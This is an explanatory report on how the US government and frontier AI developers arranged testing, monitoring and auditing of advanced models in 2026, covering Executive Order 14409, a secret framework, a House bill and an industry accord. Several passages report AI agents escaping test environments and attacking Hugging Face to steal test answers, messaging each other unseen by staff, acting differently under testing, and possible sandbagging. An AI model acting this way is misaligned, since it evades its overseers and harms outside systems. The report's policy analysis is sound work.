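# Government oversight of frontier AI: who can monitor the most advanced models, and who should bring people together to set the standards

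## What a government needs in order to oversee a frontier model

Governments that oversee frontier AI try to learn what the most advanced models can do and whether the companies that build them keep them under control. In 2023, Britain and the United States set up the first state institutes for testing such models. A few private companies still have most of the relevant knowledge, staff and equipment, and there is still no agreement on how much of it governments should demand, or through which body.

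### The models and their makers

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by running it over huge quantities of text, code and images on thousands of specialized chips and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A frontier model can do many kinds of task and is at or near the most capable level of its time. That level keeps rising, so which models count as frontier changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than twelve months behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, uses a similar twelve-month interval in its definition.

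Legislators have more often decided which models to cover by the computing power used to train them. This measure is easier to administer, but it has become a poorer guide to danger because developers now also improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. It uses a much narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency.

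Few organizations can afford to work at this level. They include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba in China. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) collects assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones as of mid-2026. That gap is within the one-year limit, though Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release.

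A developer knows more about its model than any government because it has the training data, its internal test results, including the bad ones, and the logs of what customers do with the product. It also runs versions that outsiders never see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use in their own research. Officials can learn about a public product from sources such as user complaints, academic studies and press reports, but they have no such sources for a model that stays inside the company. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where the manufacturer must file its trial plans before the trial starts.

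If developers published more, the gap between what they know and what governments know would narrow but not close. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model might assist a chemical attack would also help an attacker. Published test results also rarely include the exact test conditions or any sign of whether someone softened an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust in-house evaluation: developers cannot foresee all the effects of what they build, and they have a commercial interest in releasing it. A government therefore needs both the company's information and a way to judge it.

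### Testing, monitoring, auditing and reporting

Public debate tends to run four activities together under the name of oversight. They happen at different times and turn up different things.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. Testing before release attracts the most attention because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Testers may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, or they may improvise as an attacker would, which is called red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems that developers fixed before release. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

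A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence than one that finds some. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teams with little time or access miss flaws, so finding no danger does not show that the danger is small. The report adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. A test also covers only one version of a model, and developers keep changing their products afterwards.

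Monitoring means continuously observing a model, or the computers that train and run it, to catch what a single test would miss. During training, it can show that a company is building an unusually powerful model before that model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that the timing matters because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and because once the weights exist, nobody can readily prove that every copy is gone. A government that wants the option of slowing or steering development has far fewer sites to watch during training.

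Monitoring a model while it is in use detects misuse and harms that develop slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted more than ninety organizations whose AI tools received malicious instructions from attackers in 2025. The paper also argues that harms such as emotional dependence build up over months of conversation, so no test before release could find them. Companies hold the logs of this use, so a government that monitors it depends on what they record and hand over.

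An audit is an outside check that a company does what it says and that its safeguards work. It examines the company as much as the model. An auditor might ask whether the version on sale is the one that was safety-tested, who could have copied the weights, or whether managers overrode a warning from their own safety team. Testing the model would not answer those questions. But an auditor needs specific commitments to check against, and Brundage and colleagues find many company promises too vague to verify.

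Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority that something went wrong. It supplies real-world evidence, which the other activities often lack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. Kwon and Casper argue that incident reporting is inherently limited because officials learn about a failure but not about the ordinary operations that led up to it, so they have no baseline for spotting the next one.

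### The five parts of capacity

A government needs five kinds of capacity to oversee a frontier model: expert staff, money and computing power, access to the model, legal authority, and freedom to report what it finds. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) divides the subject differently, using a list by Reuel and colleagues of six technical areas: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring. Most of those areas are tasks, and the five kinds of capacity are the means of doing them.

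Staff are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organizations testing frontier models for safety, public and private, employ only a few hundred people in total. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the sociologists Collins and Evans's distinction between the expertise needed to hold a credible conversation with specialists and the expertise needed to do their work. It argues that regulators mostly have the first kind of expertise, and that this serves them less well as models grow more capable.

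A government needs money for technical staff and for the computing power to run large tests. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI operates on much less. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that a government with its own computing facilities can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on foreign cloud providers works under different constraints.

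Testers can have different levels of access to a model. Most outside evaluators type questions into it and read the answers, as any customer could. Deeper access might include a version without safeguards, the model's weights, training records, or interviews with employees. Companies usually grant such access under individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the testers may publish.

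Authority is the legal power to compel a company to hand over a model or a document, or to change what it is doing. Much current access depends on companies' consent instead. Even with legal authority, officials may not know where to use it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, would let officials request code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that they would have no reason to ask anyone about a model used only internally. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but registration doesn't identify the systems those developers run internally.

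Freedom to report means being able to publish a finding, or pass it to the legislature or the people at risk, without the consent of the company or a political superior. Private evaluators can lose this freedom if they depend on a developer's goodwill for their next round of access. Political superiors can also restrict what public evaluators report. In November 2026, the ABC News article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* described CAISI as lacking a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

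None of these parts can substitute for another. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model can break into the control systems of an electric utility. If it lacks skilled staff, it runs a clumsy test and the model looks harmless. If it has the staff but little computing power, they might try an attack ten times when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and they will probably miss it. If they have only ordinary customer access, they test a version whose safeguards refuse the task, and learn nothing about what a thief could do with a version that lacks those safeguards. Even if they find the danger, they cannot stop the company from releasing the model unless they have the authority, and they cannot warn the utility unless they are free to report what they found.

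### Standards and conveners

A monitoring standard is an agreed rule that sets what to measure in a model or a company, how and how often to measure it, who measures it, and what result requires action. For example, a standard might require an outside laboratory to run a set of hacking tasks on a model with its safeguards off, before release and every three months afterwards, and require the company to restrict access if the model completes more than a fifth of them. Without that last requirement, nobody would have to act on the results.

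The same requirement can have very different force as a voluntary standard, a contract term or a binding rule. A voluntary standard binds only those who accept it, and a company that breaks it mostly risks embarrassment. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publish documents on how they would manage the risks of their most capable models. Contract terms bind whoever signs them. A government can make good safety practice a condition of selling to the state, though a company that does not want the business can decline. Contracts can also restrict the overseer, as the access agreements with evaluators do. A binding rule applies whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

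Binding rules can be less demanding than voluntary guidance, which, Prabhakar and colleagues note, may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does but carries no penalty. The California and New York laws, for example, cover models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a middle course. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply gain a legal presumption that they meet the AI Act. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, so a detailed rule may be out of date by the time it comes into force.

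Before any standard exists, a convener has to bring people together. This person or body decides whom to invite, sets the agenda and receives the result. The invitations and agenda determine whose knowledge is heard and which risks are discussed. Whoever writes the draft also has an advantage, because everyone else works by amending it. The convener can then shelve the result or keep it private. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

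Different bodies can hold these powers. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit initiated the report that Bengio chairs, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, divides the powers differently. ("Super Intelligence" is the term the US government has used for AI since that month.) *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech outlet iDNES.cz, reports that the administration convenes the signatories through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence that President Trump announced in October. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. That leaves the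 industry well placed to write the first draft of any detailed standard.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The last entry follows the White House statement that Reuters summarized in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States establish the first government AI safety institutes.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers sign voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
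- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.
- **June 2025:** The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **August 2025:** The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models take effect.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the Accord.
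- **October 2026:** President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **December 2026:** The six companies face a deadline of December 31 to hire external auditors.

### Four views and five points of dispute

There are four views on who should write the monitoring standards and check that companies meet them. The first is that security agencies should do both, since they know the most about hostile states and can test models in secret before release. The second is that companies should set up their own controls and hire their own auditors at the president's request. The third is that Congress should pass a law giving the job to a civilian agency, with the power to compel answers. The fourth is that an independent standards body should write the standards and outside auditors should check that companies meet them.

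Disagreements about oversight center on five points. It is unclear how much governments can check of what companies tell them. Researchers dispute whether today's measurements are sound enough to write into a standard. The case for voluntary arrangements depends on whether companies have kept their earlier commitments. Critics of past standard-setting say that the choice of participants shaped the outcome, but testing that claim requires evidence from cases with different participants. Opponents of stronger rules argue that oversight slows innovation, which would have to be weighed against the harm that oversight prevents.

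## Security agencies test models before release

The case for putting security agencies in charge starts with the gravest harms a model could help someone cause: cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals, and the building of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to judge those dangers is secret. If a model under test finds a way into an electric utility's control system, the danger depends on whether foreign hackers already know the route, whether the utility's defenses would detect the intrusion, and how much less skill an attacker would need with the model's help. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects the US government's most sensitive ones, so it can answer those questions better than a company or university. Its staff have clearance to see the relevant intelligence, and its secure computers let them run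 a dangerous model with less risk of theft.

In April 2026, a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A government that sees such a model early can warn software makers and infrastructure operators so they can fix the flaws before attackers learn of them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

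Secret intelligence helps less with other dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their internal test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cyber test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that agents had begun leaving each other messages in May without the company's staff noticing. Catching that behavior early would have required OpenAI's internal records more than an intelligence agency's files.

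### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary system for security agencies to test frontier models. Much of the order concerns defending the government's own computers, but section 3 covers frontier models. That section gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the system: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

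The agencies first use a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" to set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Under the text in the Federal Register, the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

Developers cannot opt out of this first step, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". But the order does not specify how the NSA would test an unreleased model if its developer refused to hand it over. Such a model would probably be labeled only after release, when the NSA could use it like any other customer.

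The remaining steps depend on the developer's consent. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get it ahead of the public. A company that follows every step may therefore wait well over 30 days between handing over a model and selling it. News reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release.

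The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to make critical infrastructure more secure, so a bank or a water company might use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals can use it to find them. Mondaq's legal analysis *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Early access is commercially valuable, and a company without it may be less ready for new kinds of attack. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. CNN reported that the government had never before applied that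 label to an American company.

Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 40 days.

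Critics concluded that the voluntary system was already working as a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, relies heavily on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would offer the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The timing fits the think tank's view that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, though OpenAI described the limit as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. The episode is good evidence that officials can hold back a release by asking. But it happened before the section 3 framework existed,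 so it does not show whether written rules would restrain officials or give them another means of pressure.

The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could disable a regional power grid, section 3 would not require the developer to fix the model or the agency to warn anyone. It provides for a measurement and a period of access, and leaves the consequences to negotiation.

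### From the May draft to the signed order

The administration had considered stronger measures. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and some officials publicly compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the ideas at that stage included a working group of executives and officials to design the process, and that some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block them. On May 19, the National Cyber Director's office briefed a group that also included the smaller developer Reflection AI, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

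By then the draft was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

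*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and let China take the lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a wider overnight campaign that included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's own movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

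The president signed the order privately on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, observed that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. BGR Group found two notable differences. The final order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since the order kept the NSA's threshold and the joint choice of partners.

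Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars, wrote their criticism between the cancelled ceremony and the signing. They thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be, but conceded that it had drawbacks. A developer that took part would release its models later than one that did not. CAISI might lack the staff to review every model in the queue. A secret benchmark and a say in choosing partners would let officials favor some companies over others. They still preferred the draft to government access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. They argued that when an AI-enabled attack came, a White House without an orderly process would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

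Their larger complaint was that a few calls could undo months of work because the administration had no reliable way to settle disagreements about frontier AI. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress. The order they had feared was dead was signed a week later, but their larger complaint still applied. The action against Anthropic came ten days after the signing and did not rely on the procedure in section 3, which agencies were still designing.

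### The August framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day the National Cyber Director's office presented the framework to more than ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

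The White House decided to show the framework's text only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that this left researchers, allied governments and uninvited developers guessing what it said, and that nobody outside knew whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies absent from the briefing might decline to join because they did not know what they would be joining. The White House had declared the work complete, but Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document under review a "current draft", so it was unclear how finished the framework was.

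Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The order instead uses a cyber threshold and does not distinguish between closed and open models. During the review, the framework would limit employees' access to the model and require secure storage and detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it comes too late for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was still training and testing its models.

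Excluding open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend on security grounds. Their developers cannot recall them after release or keep users from removing their safeguards, so testing before release matters more than it does for closed models. TechCentral.ie suggested that the likely motive was competition with China. Many leading open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review has little to offer their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for them. But the framework also exempted open-weight models from American companies.

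How much the gap matters depends on how far open models lag. According to the Center for AI Safety, UK AISI found that the leading open models trailed closed frontier models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On those figures, a dangerous skill that the NSA finds in a closed model could be available to anyone, without review, within about half a year. The 30 days would still give defenders a short head start. Officials seem to have recognized this problem. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models. A week later, WIRED reported plans to include such models once they reach the frontier.

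The companies also did not know whom to deal with. Sources at several of them told CNN that the White House had named no person or office to lead the work. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were all running parts of it, and the review would involve officials from across the administration. It makes sense to share some of the work, since the NSA knows about attacks, CISA about civilian defenses and Treasury about banks. But a developer needs one office with the authority to declare a review over. Without one, any of several officials can ask for more time. The Super Intelligence Force later had a claim to lead the work as well.

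### A mandatory version: the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Their bill would keep the NSA as the tester but make testing mandatory. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

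| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Who writes the rules | Security agencies and Treasury, with a classified benchmark | Commerce Department, by regulation |
| Risks under review | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
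| Effect of a bad result | None specified | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | No provision | The developer may release the model |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since June 2 | Before two House committees |

The bill includes the consequence that the order lacks. It also assigns rule-writing and model testing to different bodies, whereas the order gives the NSA's director the leading role in both. Gottheimer presented the proposal in September as a way to "win the race the right way" rather than a brake on AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

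Without the bill's rule about lateness, an agency with too few testers could block a product indefinitely by failing to finish its work. Under the rule, developers could release models unexamined if the agency ran late. The workload could be heavy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the NSA would have about two models under review at any time if it took 30 days for each, and about four if it always used the extension. Substantially modified models would add to the number. Finishing the reviews on time would therefore depend on money and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself provides no new money.

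The bill would also rely heavily on the NSA's judgment. Under the order, a company that thinks the agency has misjudged its model can release it anyway, at some political risk, but the bill would generally require the company to follow the agency's recommendations. That would make it more important that someone can tell when the agency is wrong.

### The argument over classified standards

If the NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous models escape review, and if it sets it too low, harmless ones are delayed needlessly. Outsiders cannot detect either mistake if they cannot see the threshold or the results. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and puts the benchmark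 beyond the reach of freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approval and car safety rules, where agencies publish their criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that no outside expert can catch an error, because the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

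Defenders of classification reply that a public test would help attackers. Hickok concedes that an adversary who could study the benchmark might work out which attack methods the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the tasks in advance could also train a model to do badly on them and so keep it below the threshold.

That reply is convincing for the test tasks and detailed results, especially while the flaws a model has found remain unfixed, but less so for the threshold. An agency could publish a description of the capability that concerns it, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and keep the test tasks secret. OpenAI already does something similar. Its published Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and in August the company announced that its Astra model might be the first to reach it.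 A description would not let outsiders check a particular score, but they could judge whether the government was testing for the right thing.

The security argument hardly applies to the rest of the framework. An attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which office runs it, what the criteria for trusted partners are or how a developer can appeal. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this in August, a White House official told Axios only that the government did not have to "broadcast" something "to everyone" because it was unclassified. The official claimed discretion over what to release but gave no security reason for withholding it.

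Secrecy about procedure also makes suspicions of favoritism impossible to settle. The Center for American Progress imagines officials granting early access to one political party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other's, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Accounts of how partners were selected also conflict. OpenAI said it had shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with the government, while the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026) that officials had to approve them one by one. Publishing the criteria and a list of partners would show which account was closer to the truth.

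Groups on the left and right pressed the government to publish the framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request on August 5. On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later, more than two dozen organizations from left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect UK AISI's testing of American models.

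The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, so that someone can check the benchmark while it stays secret. Their staff already work in secure facilities under defense contracts, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The security agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The centers would also not be independent of the Defense Department, which pays for their work. They could catch a badly set threshold, but the public would still depend on the government to disclose the mistake.

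## The president brings the companies together and they check themselves

Under the voluntary framework of August 2026, the government usually first sees a model when its developer has nearly finished it. The developer's staff see it throughout training and can stop a run the same day if something goes wrong. People who want companies to check themselves point to this advantage and argue that the president should call the chief executives together, get commitments from them and press them to follow through.

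### What a president can do quickly

A head of government can bring rival companies to an agreement faster than a legislature can. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and discussed the idea with him. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft. On September 29, about a week after the dinner, six executives signed the Accord at a White House lunch. President Trump announced a task force five days later.

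A president can also make federal agencies work together. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the police, the intelligence agencies, health officials and consumer regulators would all have some claim to the case. The White House can decide which of them leads, which no agency could do alone.

Supporters also fear that heavier rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump has rejected calls for more regulation on that ground, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The argument has some merit if the leading Chinese systems are only three to eight months behind, because a licensing process that delayed each new American model by three months could use up much of that lead. Controls that companies run during training need not delay a release.

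The last argument for this approach is that a modest agreement is better than none. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could accept. Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers would probably have argued for months over a detailed text.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has compared the approach with finance. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* cites an interview with The Wall Street Journal in which he said that the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out models of risk together with the industry. But both regulators already had the legal power to inspect and punish firms while cooperating with them. Nobody at the September lunch had comparable powers over AI developers.

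### The testing incidents of summer 2026

The Accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test got into computer systems they had no permission to use. In mid-July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its systems that an AI had carried out from start to finish. On July 21, after Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*).

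Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced them to an error in how an outside firm had set up the tests. On August 4, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta announced a case the next day. Irregular, the testing firm involved, attributed it to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

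These cases show different things about the companies. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment meant to contain them. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, and UK AISI had granted it deliberately. All the models then did things that nobody had authorized, which is a fault in the models or their instructions. But several of the containment failures happened at the kind of outside organization that companies hire to check their safety, so a developer that relies on outside testers has to check the testers' security too.

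By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for companies to pace the development of new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The president blamed "negative forces" for such concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that Amodei had already gone further in June by calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four kinds of risk, so at least one signatory wanted more than the Accord contains.

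### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

In the first layer, a company uses internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies had disclosed such behavior over the summer. For example, an alarm might alert staff whenever a model under test contacts an outside computer.

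The second layer is an internal team. It checks whether the controls work, because a control can fail without anyone noticing, and makes sure someone fixes any problem it finds. For example, the team might trigger the alarm on purpose to see how long the night shift takes to respond.

For the third layer, the company works with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that the alarm was operating as intended even if the company had deliberately connected it to only one of its five test environments. Someone would also have to judge whether the control was good enough, but the Accord has no common measure for that. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, and two companies could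 pass very different examinations.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and ensures that managers act on the findings. A director can ask the chief executive why a launch went ahead despite a warning, which a junior safety engineer may find hard to do. The committee's value depends on what "independent" means, and the Accord does not define it. A founder who controls most of the votes could replace directors who asked too many such questions.

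All four layers report upward inside the company. None requires the company to tell the government, its customers or a competitor about an incident.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. That commitment could eventually matter more than the other four, because it might give auditors the common measure they lack. But the meetings could also expose the companies to antitrust suits. An analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that plaintiffs have already filed such suits, accusing developers of coordinating the pace of AI development. Congress could pass a law protecting safety meetings from these suits, but a voluntary accord offers no such protection, so cautious company lawyers may keep the discussion general.

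### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

The president signed alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Their companies include most of the best-known American developers and the leading maker of AI chips.

Several executives attended the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Without Microsoft and Amazon, the Accord has a large gap, since both sell AI services to businesses worldwide. Crowell & Moring notes that few companies train frontier models but very many deploy them, and that it is unclear whether any of the deployers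 will adopt the Accord.

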